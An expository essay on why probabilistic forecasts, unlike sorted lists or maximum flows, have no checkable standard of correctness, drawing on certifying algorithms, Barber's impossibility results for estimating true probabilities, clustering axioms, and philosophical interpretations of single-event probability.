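# Why prediction has no well-defined notion of correctness, while sorting and max-flow do

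## What makes a sorted list or a maximum flow correct, and what is different about a forecast?

Probabilistic prediction assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event whose outcome nobody yet knows, such as rain tomorrow, a patient's relapse or a borrower's default. Weather services have published such numbers for decades, and computer programs now produce them in enormous quantity for doctors, lenders, advertisers and language model users. A language model works by assigning probabilities to possible next words. A forecasting program can contain mistakes like any other program, but it is harder to say what it would mean for its output to be correct.

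For most tasks in an algorithms textbook, it is easy to say what makes an answer correct. A sorting program is correct if it returns the same numbers in order. A maximum-flow program is correct if it finds the largest amount that a network of pipes or roads can carry from one point to another. Gopalan and Hu (2025) contrast prediction with these two tasks in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of research on how to interpret predicted probabilities, and say that prediction has no comparable standard. The problem is much older than their survey. Statisticians, meteorologists and philosophers of probability have proposed many standards for a good forecaster, including agreement with a true probability, small average error, a match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and good results for the people who act on the forecasts. They still disagree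 about which of these, if any, should count as correctness.

### A sorted list

A specification states which outputs are correct for each input. Namjoshi and Zuck (2025), in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, treat it as a set of pairs, each consisting of an input and a correct output. For sorting, a pair of number lists belongs to the specification if the output is a rearrangement of the input and its entries never decrease. Both conditions are needed, because a program that printed (1,2,3) for every input would always satisfy the ordering condition, and one that copied its input would always satisfy the rearrangement condition. Both conditions depend only on the two lists, not on the program's method.

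One pass along the output is enough to check that it is in order. Checking that it is a rearrangement of the input takes more work. Namjoshi and Zuck point out that, without help, this is about as hard as sorting the list. They propose a certificate, an extra output that lets anyone easily check that an answer meets its specification. For sorting, the certificate lists, for each place in the output, the place in the input that the number came from. If the input is (3,1,2) and the output is (1,2,3), the certificate is (2,3,1), because the 1 came from place 2, the 2 from place 3 and the 3 from place 1.

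A sorting program can produce this list with almost no extra computation. Bubblesort, a textbook method that repeatedly swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, can start with the index list (1,2,3) and make every swap in both the numbers and the indices. On (3,1,2), it swaps the 3 with the 1 and then the 3 with the 2. The same swaps turn the index list into (2,1,3) and then (2,3,1).

Namjoshi and Zuck's checker makes two passes. On the first, it compares each output entry with the next and stops with an error if the earlier entry is larger. On the second, it applies three tests to each entry in the index list: the index must lie between 1 and the length of the list, the input number at that index must equal the output number at the current position, and the index must not have appeared before. To detect repeats, the checker keeps a row of marks, all blank at the start, and fills in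 the matching mark for each index it reads.

| Place in output | Index in certificate | Input number at that index | Output number | Index already marked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | no |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | no |

The marks keep the checker from accepting an output that uses the same input entry twice. Suppose a faulty program turned (3,1,2) into (1,1,3). That output is in order, and every number in it occurs in the input. The only index list that matches its numbers to places in the input is (2,2,1), and the checker rejects this list at the second entry because index 2 is already marked. Namjoshi and Zuck call this property soundness, meaning that an incorrect output has no certificate that passes the check.

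The work of checking grows in proportion to the length of the list, with roughly four million elementary tests for a million numbers. Because the certificate depends only on the specification, the same checker works for bubblesort and every other sorting method, including those not yet invented. Namjoshi and Zuck proved their checker correct with a proof assistant, so the user trusts fourteen lines of checker instead of a whole sorting program.

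### A maximum flow

A person can more or less see whether a list is in order, but it is harder to see whether a flow is maximum, because that depends on how it compares with every other possible flow.

The input to a maximum-flow problem is a network of one-way links, each with a capacity, and two special points, a source s and a destination t. A flow assigns to each link an amount between zero and the link's capacity, so that as much leaves every point other than s and t as arrives there. Its value is the net amount that leaves s. The specification requires a flow whose value no other flow exceeds. Here is a small network with two intermediate points, a and b, and a flow through it.

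| Link | Capacity | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| s→a | 3 | 3 |
| s→b | 2 | 2 |
| a→b | 1 | 1 |
| a→t | 2 | 2 |
| b→t | 3 | 3 |

Three units arrive at a and three leave, one to b and two to t. Three units arrive at b, two from s and one from a, and three leave. The value of the flow is 5.

Infinitely many other flows would fit through this network, so nobody can show that 5 is the maximum by trying them all. A cut settles the matter. A cut is a division of the points into two groups, with s in one and t in the other, and its capacity is the total capacity of the links that lead from the group of s to the group of t. Put s on one side and a, b and t on the other. The links that cross are s→a and s→b, with capacities 3 and 2, so the cut has capacity 5. Everything that travels from s to t has to cross the dividing line. In general,

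value of the flow = amount crossing forwards − amount crossing back ≤ capacity of the cut.

No flow in this network can therefore exceed 5, and the flow in the table reaches 5.

Suppose instead that a faulty program had returned a flow of 4, with two units going by way of a and two by way of b. This flow is valid, since no link exceeds its capacity and nothing piles up on the way. But the program could not certify it as maximum, because that would take a cut of capacity 4, and the network's only four cuts have capacities 5, 5, 5 and 6. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) use cuts in this way as witnesses for maximum flows in *Certifying Algorithms*, and they describe the work of checking as negligible compared with that of computing the flow. Showing that a matching cut always exists requires a theorem, but a user who has both the flow and the cut doesn't need it, because the inequality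 above is enough to prove that the flow is maximum.

### A specification, an algorithm and a check

Sorting and maximum flow each have a clear specification, algorithms that meet it, and a fast way to check any single answer. Other problems often have only some of these advantages.

The halting problem asks whether a given program will ever stop. Its specification is clear, since the correct answer is "yes" if the program stops and "no" if it runs forever. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm meets this specification for all programs, but some individual answers are easy to check. If a "yes" comes with the number of steps after which the program stops, a checker can run the program for that many steps to confirm it. The Hamiltonian path problem asks whether a network contains a route that visits every point exactly once. The route itself certifies a "yes". For a "no", Namjoshi and Zuck could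 suggest little better than translating the question into a logical formula and giving a possibly very long proof that nothing satisfies it.

A correct algorithm also doesn't guarantee a correct program. McConnell and colleagues describe a case from LEDA, a software library that two of them, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, developed. In 1991 the library gained a program for deciding whether a network is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on a flat page with no lines crossing. The program was based on a famous algorithm with a sound proof. In 1993 a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher a network for which the program had returned "non-planar", along with a planar drawing of it. The drawing immediately proved that the answer was wrong, though they needed some days to find the bug.

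The same paper reports that version 4.2 of Mathematica, a widely used program for mathematics, returned 2 as the minimum of x subject to the conditions x = 1 and x = 2. No number satisfies both conditions, so a reader who knows nothing about the software can tell that the answer is wrong.

### A forecast

A service that forecasts rain uses information about a coming day, such as the air pressure, the humidity and the season. This information makes up the features, written x. The outcome, written y, is 1 if it rains that day and 0 if it stays dry. A predictor is a rule p that assigns to each x a number p(x) between 0 and 1, read as the probability that y = 1.

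To say what p(x) ought to be, Gopalan and Hu start from a model of nature. They assume a fixed probability distribution over cases, from which each new case, with its features and its outcome, is a random draw. Under that assumption every x has a true probability,

p\*(x) = E[y | x],

the average of y over all cases with the features x. Since y is only ever 0 or 1, this average is simply the share of ones. If rain follows on 60% of the days with certain features, then p\* is 0.6 for those features. Statisticians call p\* the Bayes optimal predictor.

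Nobody ever sees a value of p\*, only outcomes, which are zeros and ones drawn according to p\*. Gopalan and Hu therefore reject as unworkable the obvious specification, that a predictor is correct if p(x) equals p\*(x), or comes close to it, for every x. This is why they write that in prediction "there is no well-defined notion of what constitutes correctness". They turn instead to two complementary substitutes. One is low loss, where a loss is a numerical penalty for error. The other is calibration, which means that among cases given the prediction v, a fraction v have outcome 1.

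No certificate can prove that a forecast such as p(x) = 0.6 is correct. A checker would receive the features, the forecast and the certificate, but these don't determine p\*(x). All three could be the same whether rain follows on 60% of such days or on 30%, so a checker that accepted the forecast in the first case would also accept it in the second, where it is wrong. Including a long record of past weather in the certificate wouldn't fix this, since a dry climate can produce a wet run. The only sound checker is therefore one that rejects every forecast. In sorting and maximum flow, by contrast, the input determines which outputs are correct. Namjoshi and Zuck raise a related problem in software engineering when they leave open how to certify a machine-learning model for a task whose specification is imprecise or incomplete.

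Gopalan and Hu's step from our lack of access to p\* to the conclusion that correctness is not well defined can be resisted. Within their model p\* is well defined, and the statement that p equals p\* is either true or false, much as it is either true or false that a given program never halts. On that reading, prediction has a specification but no way to check whether it has been met. Their stronger wording needs the further premise that the distribution is only a modelling assumption and that outside the model there is nothing for p(x) to match.

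Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability comes from a prediction method, and so depends on somebody's choice of which information to use and how to turn it into a number. Even the 1/6 for a face of a fair die depends on choosing to ignore everything about the throw except the symmetry of the die. Höltgen also quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, who says that if the meaning of probability stays unsettled, "we don't even know what it is that the ideal algorithm should satisfy".

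### Yes, no and sixty per cent

Some predictions are easy to check. If the forecaster announces only "rain" or "no rain", the announcement is right if it matches the outcome y and wrong otherwise. The only added difficulty compared with sorting is that the user has to wait a day to find out.

Rain and dry weather are both compatible with a 60% forecast of rain, so seeing the outcome does not settle whether the forecast was correct. Both outcomes are also compatible with a forecast of 90%. According to Höltgen, the difference between 0.6 and 0.9 emerges over many forecasts: of a hundred events at 0.6, one expects roughly sixty to happen, and of a hundred at 0.9, roughly ninety. This standard applies to a collection of forecasts and does not show whether any one of them is correct. Forecasts of exactly 0 and exactly 1 are a partial exception. Rain refutes a forecast of 0, but a dry day does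 not show that 0 was right, since the true probability could have been 0.1.

Rounding every probability to "yes" or "no" so that it can be marked right or wrong discards much of what people want from a forecast. Gopalan and Hu describe a person who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by going without one on a wet day. If the chance of rain is q, the average loss is 0.1 × (1 − q) with the umbrella and 0.9 × q without it, so this person should carry it whenever q is at least 0.1. That means carrying it at a 20% chance of rain but not at a 5% chance, although both round to "no".

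Yes/no prediction has a clear specification and can be checked decisively once the outcome is known, but no algorithm can always meet that specification when the features don't determine the outcome. If it rains on 60% of the days with features x, the best fixed rule that uses only x is to predict rain on all of them, and it will be wrong on 40%. A probability at least lets the forecaster state how uncertain the outcome is given the features.

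### Other tasks without a clear mark

Some ordinary computations are harder to check than sorting. Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* dealt with software for which the tester has no oracle, meaning no practical way to decide whether an output is right. This is common, because people often write a program to get an answer they cannot get by other means. Weyuker discussed one remedy, which is to have a second team independently write a program for the same task and compare the results. If the results differ, at least one program is wrong. Matching results raise confidence but don't prove that the programs are correct, since both teams can make the same mistake.

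The definition of π fixes its billionth decimal digit, even though hardly anyone could confirm that digit by hand. A program based on a different formula will very probably expose an error in any long run of digits. When two weather models both give a 60% chance of rain, their agreement is some evidence for that figure, but there is no definition from which a third party could work out the right one. The programs Weyuker describes are hard to test because checking their output is impractical or impossible, though it may be entirely clear what they are supposed to compute.

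Clustering resembles forecasting more than sorting or maximum flow does. The task is to group similar items, given only the distances between them. Six items at positions 0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and 101 on a line could form three pairs, or a group of four and a group of two. Both answers are sensible, and the input gives no basis for choosing between them.

Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, tried to define clustering by listing three properties that any method should have. Scale invariance means that multiplying all the distances by the same number leaves the groups unchanged. Richness means that every possible grouping is the answer for some set of distances. Consistency means that the grouping stays the same if items in the same group move closer together and items in different groups move further apart. Each property sounds harmless, but Kleinberg proved that no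 method has all three. Consistency is the main source of the problem. Suppose a method puts the points 0, 1, 10 and 11 into one group. Then 0 and 1 move closer until they almost touch, as do 10 and 11, while no other distance changes. The points now form two tight pairs with a wide gap between them, but a consistent method must still return one group of four.

*Measures of Clustering Quality* (Ackerman and Ben-David, 2008) argues, in reply to Kleinberg, that the impossibility comes largely from his formalism. Instead of requiring a method to name one best grouping, the paper considers measures that score how good a given grouping is. When within-group distances shrink, the old grouping's score must not fall, but another grouping may overtake it. Kleinberg's three requirements, restated for such measures, are compatible, and several natural measures satisfy them. This removes the contradiction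 but still does not specify what a correct clustering is. Ackerman and Ben-David acknowledge that there is no independent definition of clustering against which to test their axioms, so they could only compare the axioms with clear examples and counterexamples.

Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, avoided the conflict between the three requirements in another way, by letting a method return groups within groups. Such a method can keep the group of four and also list the two pairs inside it. They proved that the requirements, adapted to hierarchies, are then compatible, even if the items' labels must also make no difference. But uncountably many methods satisfy all these requirements. These methods agree on clusters that lie far enough apart but can differ elsewhere, so the requirements do not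 single out one method as correct.

Prediction and clustering both lack an agreed specification, but for different reasons. In clustering, all the relevant data are available, and people disagree about which grouping they want. Most people who ask for a forecast would gladly accept p\*(x), but no one can show it to them.

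## Why can a predictor not be checked against the true probabilities?

Suppose that p\* exists, leaving aside whether anything outside a model corresponds to it. Then we could call a predictor correct if it is close to p\*, for instance if |p(x) − p\*(x)|, averaged over all cases, is below 0.05. This specification is clear, but it is hard to check whether a particular predictor meets it.

### Two worlds with the same data

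Suppose that medical records for a disease are so detailed that no two people have the same features. In world A, a fixed rule determines who falls ill. The rule was made long ago by tossing a fair coin once for each person and recording 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so p\*(x) is 0 or 1 for everyone. In world B, a fair coin is tossed for each person when the time comes to determine whether they fall ill, so p\*(x) is 1/2 for everyone.

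A researcher records one outcome for each of n people. In world B, every sequence of n zeros and ones has probability 1/2ⁿ. The same is true in world A, because the tosses that produced the rule were also fair and independent. The worlds differ only in when the tosses happened, and the records do not include that information. Any test of the records therefore gives each verdict with the same probability in both worlds.

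The predictor that assigns 1/2 to everyone is exactly right in world B and wrong by 1/2 for every person in world A. A checker that accepts it 95% of the time in world B will also accept it 95% of the time in world A.

It matters that nobody knows the rule. Someone who had found it could forecast every outcome in world A with certainty, and twenty correct forecasts in a row would be strong evidence for world A, since the chance of that in world B is about one in a million. But failing to find a rule doesn't show that there is none. More generally, as Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) explain in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, we cannot determine from outcomes alone whether nature's probabilities are all 0 and 1 or lie somewhere in between.

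*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) describes an ordinary case with the same structure as World A. For each X-ray scan in a group, a model gives a 50% chance that the bone will need a cast. The scans may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly call for a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell them apart. With one label per scan, half the labels are positive in either case.

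### A second look

If a person could live through the same year ten times, we could tell the two worlds apart. All ten outcomes would certainly be the same in world A, but the probability of this in world B is 2/1024, or about one in 500. Two runs for each of ten people would also work, since the chance that all ten pairs match in world B is 1/1024.

Ahdritz and colleagues apply the same method to the scans by asking a second, independent doctor about each one. If the scans are ambiguous, the answer pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 occur equally often, but if each scan is clear, only 00 and 11 occur.

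The reason is a short calculation. Two independent outcomes with the same features are both 1 with probability p\*(x)², whereas a single outcome is 1 with probability p\*(x). Over a large group of people,

share of pairs with two ones − (share of ones)² = variance of p\* across the group.

In world A this is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, and in world B it is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0. We can learn the average of p\* in the group from single outcomes, but not its spread.

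Pairs of outcomes do not fully determine the distribution of p\* either. Suppose that in one population half the people have p\* = 1/4 and half have p\* = 3/4. In another, three quarters have p\* = 1/2, an eighth have 0 and an eighth have 1. Pairs and triples of outcomes have the same distribution in both populations. The difference first appears with four outcomes per person, when all four are 1 for about 16.0% of people in the first population and 17.2% in the second. Ahdritz and colleagues show in general that k outcomes per case give good estimates of the averages of p\*, p\*² and so on up to the k-th power, and that the full distribution of p\* can be estimated more and more closely as k grows.

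Many forecasts are about events that happen only once, so nobody can collect a second outcome. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge this for a patient's health outcome. Researchers often use the spread of several annotators' labels instead, as *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) does because p\* is unobserved. This works when the question is how an annotator would label a scan, but not when it is whether a bone would heal without a cast, because doctors' opinions are not observations of healing. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), Dawid considers reading a one-off weather probability as an average over repetitions of the whole history of weather on Earth, but finds this closer to science fiction than to science because nobody can observe more than one universe.

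Even real repetitions are informative only if the runs are alike. *Facts, Values and Quanta*, a paper on probability in quantum mechanics, considers a coin that is biased towards heads on some tosses and towards tails on others. A record of its tosses could look just like a fair coin's, so the record alone cannot show that every toss has the same probability. In *Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?*, Kim (2024) uses a strict definition of learning, which requires a machine to be right most of the time and assured of it. Kim similarly proves that, under this definition, a machine can learn true probabilities only if it can compute them as frequencies in a population whose outcomes share the same distribution, though the outcomes may depend on one another.

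### Barber's theorem

Certainty may be too much to ask for. A pollster doesn't know the exact share of voters who favour a candidate, but can give an interval that contains the true share 95% of the time and gets narrower as the sample grows. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, asked whether anyone can give such an interval for p\*(x).

The set-up is as follows. A procedure receives n cases with their features and outcomes, all drawn independently from one distribution, and then the features of a new case. It returns an interval C(x) that is supposed to contain the new case's true probability. The requirement is that

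Pr[ p\*(x) ∈ C(x) ] ≥ 1 − α for every possible distribution of cases,

where α is the permitted failure rate, say 0.1. This is a fairly weak demand, because the interval only has to succeed on average over new cases. It could fail every time for some rare kind of patient.

Barber proved that if no feature value ever repeats, such an interval must also contain the new *outcome*, which is 0 or 1, with probability at least 1 − α. (Technically, the condition is that each single value of x has probability zero, as with exact measurements on a continuous scale.) Suppose p\* is 1/2 everywhere and α is 0.1. The outcome is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, so an interval can contain it 90% of the time only if it includes both 0 and 1, and therefore everything between them, at least 80% of the time.

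A second theorem gives the smallest average width any such procedure can achieve. This minimum depends on the values of p\* but not on n. When every case has the same true probability, the minimum for a 90% interval is as follows.

| True probability of every case | Smallest possible average width |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 |

For the first row, a procedure could ignore the data and return the full range nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time. Its output would also contain p\* 90% of the time, with an average width of 0.9, and no number of records makes it possible to beat that. However, 10,000 outcomes, half of them ones, are enough to estimate the *average* of p\* to within about one percentage point. In the last row, the average is 0.01, so at most one person in a hundred could be certain to fall ill. This leaves little room for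 hidden variation, so the intervals can be short.

The proof is the two-worlds argument on a larger scale. We draw a list of M people from any distribution, toss a coin with bias p\*(x) for each person, and write the result next to the name. We then define a new world in which each case is a person drawn at random from this list, and the outcome is the recorded result. In this world all true probabilities are 0 or 1. The procedure has to work for every distribution, so its intervals must contain these zeros and ones.

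The researcher could notice the change only if the same person came up twice, and Barber bounds the chance of that by n²/M. With 1,000 records and a list of a billion people, the chance is at most one in a thousand, and M can be as large as one likes. The procedure must therefore return much the same intervals in the original world, and those intervals must contain the outcomes there too. Barber notes that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues had used this kind of construction in 2005. The construction works equally well with hidden probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, or any others with the right average, so reporting a few isolated points instead of an interval doesn't avoid the problem.

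A predictor can still be good. If p\* changes gradually with x, a simple averaging method may come very close to it. Barber's theorem is about what a user can be assured of without assumptions, which is the same however good the predictor is.

### Counting repeated cases

In practice feature values often do repeat. Many patients share an age, a sex and a diagnosis. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, worked out how much repetition it takes. Suppose that x has M equally likely values. They proved that the average width of an assumption-free interval is at least a constant times

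min( M^(1/4) / n^(1/2), 1 ),

where the constant depends on the failure rate and on how noisy the outcomes are. If M is much larger than n², the width cannot shrink. If M is much smaller than n², it can.

The boundary lies at n² because repeats come in pairs. Among n records there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has the same features with probability 1/M, so one expects about n²/(2M) matching pairs. It is the arithmetic of shared birthdays, where 23 people are enough to make a match more likely than not. For 1,000 records:

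| Possible feature values (M) | Expected matching pairs | M^(1/4) / n^(1/2), capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,995 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0005 | 1 |

The second row is surprising. With 10,000 possible values and 1,000 records, a new patient has about a 90% chance of having features that appear nowhere in the records, and yet informative intervals are possible. Lee and Barber's procedure begins with a guess g(x) at the true probabilities, perhaps from a model trained on other data, and uses the repeated values to measure how wrong the guess is. For a value seen twice, with outcomes y₁ and y₂, their measure reduces to

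(y₁ − g)(y₂ − g), which on average equals (p\* − g)².

With the guess g = 1/2, the product is 1/4 when a person's two outcomes agree and −1/4 when they differ. In world A they always agree, so the average is 1/4 and the calculated error is 1/2, which is correct. In world B agreements and disagreements cancel, so the calculated error is zero, which is also correct. With only one outcome per person, the best available substitute is (y − g)², which is always 1/4 in both worlds.

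Chance determines which values repeat, so the error measured at those values is a fair indication of the error elsewhere, including at values nobody has seen. The procedure then widens the guess into an interval. If the average error is 0.01, for example, at most one case in ten can be off by more than 0.1. The guarantee holds even for a bad guess, but the interval is narrow only if the guess was good. The guarantee also holds only on average across cases, so it doesn't apply to the forecast for any one patient.

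Modern predictors often have too few records to reach the boundary. Thirty yes/no questions allow about a billion combinations of answers. If all were equally likely, the boundary would be about 33,000 records. With sixty questions, it would be about a billion. Real answers cluster, so the boundary depends on the number of combinations that make up most of the population, which may be far smaller. Lee and Barber's lower bound stays the same even if we know exactly how common each combination is.

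The difficulty largely goes away when a researcher can collect repeated outcomes for the same x. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, show that two independent outcomes for each x make informative intervals for p\* possible without any assumption about its form. So the kind of data can matter more than the amount. In an example from *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026), all the training cases have x = 0, where outcomes are fair coin tosses, while the outcome at x = 1 depends on a hidden bit that never affects the others. One case at x = 1 would reveal the bit, which no number of further cases at x = 0 could do.

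### What assumptions buy

Statisticians often estimate probabilities for individual cases, but the guarantees for their methods rest on assumptions that exclude worlds like A.

The simplest assumption is that there are only a few types of case. A lender who sorts 100,000 borrowers into ten equal types can find the default rate of each type to within about one percentage point. If x contains only the type, this rate is p\*(x), and the lender can check a predictor against it well enough for practical purposes. If the lender also has each borrower's full transaction history, using this rate as p\*(x) means assuming that only the type matters. The lender could test that assumption by splitting a type by another feature, but every split leaves fewer borrowers in each group, and once each group holds one borrower, there are no frequencies left to compare. Dwork and colleagues observe that data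 sets with genome-wide risk factors or browsing histories typically give every individual a unique set of features, so the prediction can't be read as a frequency.

Another assumption is smoothness, which means that cases with similar features have similar true probabilities. The forecaster can then estimate a case's probability by averaging the outcomes of its nearest neighbours. Barber gives the typical error of this method as roughly n^(−1/(2+d)), where n is the number of records and d is the number of features. Ignoring constant factors, the error with a million records is about 0.01 for one feature and about 0.3 for ten. Reducing the error to 0.1 with ten features would take a trillion records.

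A parametric model relies on much stronger assumptions. Logistic regression, for example, assumes that the logarithm of the odds, p\*/(1 − p\*), is a weighted sum of the features, so only the weights need to be estimated. If this assumption holds, the typical error is around √(d/n), or 0.003 for ten features and a million records. This is far smaller than the error for nearest neighbours, entirely because of the assumed formula.

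Data can refute such assumptions but cannot fully confirm them. If a model implies that risk rises steadily with age, and among thousands of patients it falls after sixty, the model is wrong. But p\* is constant in World B, the smoothest possible case, and jumps between 0 and 1 from one person to the next in World A, the roughest. When each person is seen only once, the two worlds produce the same records, so a test that usually passes smooth worlds like B will pass A just as often.

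Barber's review of earlier work shows that intervals can adapt only partly, if at all, to an unknown degree of smoothness in p\*, so the user has to assume some minimum in advance. If the interval has to be reliable at a given x, no procedure can give narrow intervals when p\* is very smooth and wide ones when it is not. If it has to be reliable only for most values of x, it can take advantage of extra smoothness, but only up to twice the assumed minimum.

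Wrong assumptions can also produce false confidence. Johnson and colleagues tried several standard methods on an artificial p\* that varied slowly in some places and rapidly in others. Two of these were an ensemble, which measures uncertainty by how much separately trained models disagree, and a Gaussian process classifier, which assumes in advance how quickly p\* is likely to vary. Given plenty of data, both fitted the wrong curve where p\* varied rapidly and gave low uncertainty estimates there. A third method gave a high uncertainty estimate in a place where it fitted well. The method trained on pairs of outcomes gave uncertainty estimates that matched its real error, even where it fitted badly.

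Bayesian methods start with a range of possible models and shift weight towards those that fit the data. As Ahdritz and colleagues point out, the weight is guaranteed to eventually gather around the truth only if the truth is among the models considered, which in practice is often very difficult or impossible to test.

A sceptical user can't check the output of these methods the way they can check a maximum flow with a cut. Defenders can fairly point out that nobody believes in secret lists of coin tosses and that all science assumes some regularity. That is a good reason to use the methods, but it doesn't provide a way to check them. The rough alternative can also be realistic. In the X-ray example, it only requires that doctors can see something in a scan that the model misses.

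Correctness is clearly defined within a model, but when cases do not repeat, we need further assumptions to verify that a predictor is correct. Outcomes can rule out some bad predictors, such as one that assigns 0.9 to everybody in a population where half fall ill. But no amount of such evidence will rule out the predictor that assigns 1/2 to everybody, whether in world B, where it is correct, or in world A, where it is wrong about every person.

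## Does a single event have a true probability?

The true probability p\*(x) is a fact about the group of people who share the features x. A patient who asks about her own risk wants a number for herself, but x contains only what somebody chose to record about her.

### One patient, several rates

Suppose Clara smokes and runs marathons, and wants to know how likely she is to develop a certain disease in the next ten years. A register followed 100,000 people for ten years, with these results.

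| Group | People | Fell ill | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100,000 | 5,000 | 5% |
| Smokers | 20,000 | 2,400 | 12% |
| Marathon runners | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Marathon runners who smoke | 50 | not counted | unknown |

Clara fits every row. Her risk is 12% if we class her as a smoker and 1% if we class her as a runner. The last row describes her best, but the other rows don't determine the rate in that row. Any number of the fifty people in it, from none to all, could have fallen ill without changing the totals above.

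If four of the fifty turn out to have developed the disease, the rate is 8%. But Clara's mother had the disease, and only three of the fifty also had a mother with it. One of those three fell ill. Matching more of Clara's details makes the group more like her but leaves less data, and nobody in the register also matches her age, weight and blood pressure.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the group of similar cases whose frequency serves as the probability of a single case. John Venn pointed out in 1866 that every individual has countless attributes and so belongs to countless groups. In 1949, Hans Reichenbach recommended using the smallest group with reliable statistics. This doesn't help when an individual belongs to two groups with different rates and neither group contains the other. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert,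 2025) defines the problem for an individual as exactly this situation.

They discuss a puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only ten of whom paid. Ten spectators are boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The probability that he failed to pay seems to be 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether he is grouped with all the spectators, the scouts or the Canadians. But the counts together show that he paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers, and only ten people paid, so one payer must be both a scout and a Canadian, which only Alfred is. Had eleven people paid, the counts would have been consistent with either answer, as they are in Clara's case.

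### Frequencies

Kyburg (2013), in *Objective Probability*, defends using the frequencies of groups for single events. Kyburg argues that every event is unique and every event belongs to kinds, against the common view that frequencies suit only repeatable events, such as coin tosses. Nobody can repeat yesterday's toss with its exact height and spin, yet we sensibly count it with other tosses. Similarly, someone who wonders whether their friend Sam will be home tonight can use their rough idea of how often Sam goes out on weeknights. We learn from experience which similarities matter, so the choice of group isn't a matter of taste.

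Kyburg turns Reichenbach's advice into a formal rule. The rule considers the groups that Clara belongs to and whose rates we know, and keeps a group's rate only if every group with a different rate contains that group. The rate for smokers survives comparison with the rate for everyone, but not with the rate for runners, because neither group contains the other. The rate for runners fails for the same reason, which leaves Clara with no probability. Kyburg therefore lets rates be intervals, which conflict only if neither lies inside the other. Before anyone counts the cases among the fifty runners who smoke, we know only that their rate lies between 0 and 1. That interval conflicts with no other, so it becomes Clara's probability, but it is useless to her. If four cases among the fifty justify a narrower interval, such as 2% to 19%, that becomes her probability instead.

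On this view, a forecast is correct if it matches the frequency in the group defined by the evidence. Two people with different evidence can give different numbers for Clara and both be correct, just as two people can validly draw different conclusions from different premises.

Other frequentists define a probability as the limit that a frequency approaches in an endless series of trials under the same conditions. Dawid describes an urn that poses a problem for this definition. It starts with one red ball and one green ball, and each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. The share of red draws always approaches a limit, but the limit differs from run to run and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the limit is 0.9, it would be odd to conclude that the first draw had a 90% chance of being red, since the urn then held one ball of each colour.

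Tosses of a coin whose bias was picked at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, have the same probabilities as the draws. For example, the chance of two reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the chance of two heads is the average of p² over all biases p, which is also 1/3. If the frequency of heads settles at 0.9, the coin had that bias from the first toss, whereas in the urn the same limit came from chance in the early draws. We can't tell from the outcomes which of these happened.

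### Physical chance

In the 1950s Karl Popper stopped interpreting probabilities as frequencies and began interpreting them as physical tendencies, which he called propensities. Suppose a die is loaded to show six a quarter of the time, and a single throw of a fair die is slipped into a long series of its throws. The frequency of six in the series is 1/4, but the probability of six on the fair die's throw is surely 1/6. Popper concluded that a probability belongs to the physical arrangement that produces an outcome. An arrangement can have a propensity even if it operates only once, just as arsenic is poisonous even if nobody swallows it.

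If Popper is right, a single event has a true probability, and a forecast is correct if it equals that probability. Propensities would also explain why frequencies are stable. Radioactive decay is the most persuasive example. Two atoms of the same isotope have the same probability of decaying in the next hour, and no known measurement of either atom allows a better forecast. The philosopher David Lewis linked chance to belief by proposing that someone who knows an event has a 0.6 chance of happening, and has no other relevant information, should be 60% confident that it will happen.

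For a patient, however, it isn't obvious what the arrangement is. Clara's body has one tendency if we describe it as a smoker's and another if we describe it as a marathon runner's. If the description includes the position of every molecule, the chance of illness may be 0 or 1, or some number that nobody could work out. Lewis's principle applies only once we know the chance, so we can't use it to find one.

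*The propensity theory* (2007) tries to solve this problem by restating propensities in terms of causal models and decisions. It also addresses a puzzle from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. If a machine tends to make faulty bolts, the rules of probability also give a probability that a given faulty bolt came from that machine. But the bolt has no tendency to have come from anywhere, so not every probability can be a propensity.

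### Personal belief

After American troops killed Osama bin Laden, Barack Obama described the decision to send them as a 55/45 situation, because nobody could say for certain that bin Laden was in the building. There was no long record of similar raids to consult, and bin Laden was either there or not. For the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, a probability is a particular person's confidence that something is the case, given the information they have at that moment, and their bets reveal how confident they are. A number like Obama's therefore doesn't have to come from a frequency or a physical chance.

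De Finetti's only requirement is coherence, which rules out sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone gives both rain and dry weather a probability of 0.6. They will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth one euro if it rains, and the same for a ticket worth one euro if it stays dry. Together the tickets cost 1.20 euros and pay out exactly one euro, so the buyer is sure to lose 20 cents. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 avoid this loss, and so do 0.01 and 0.99.

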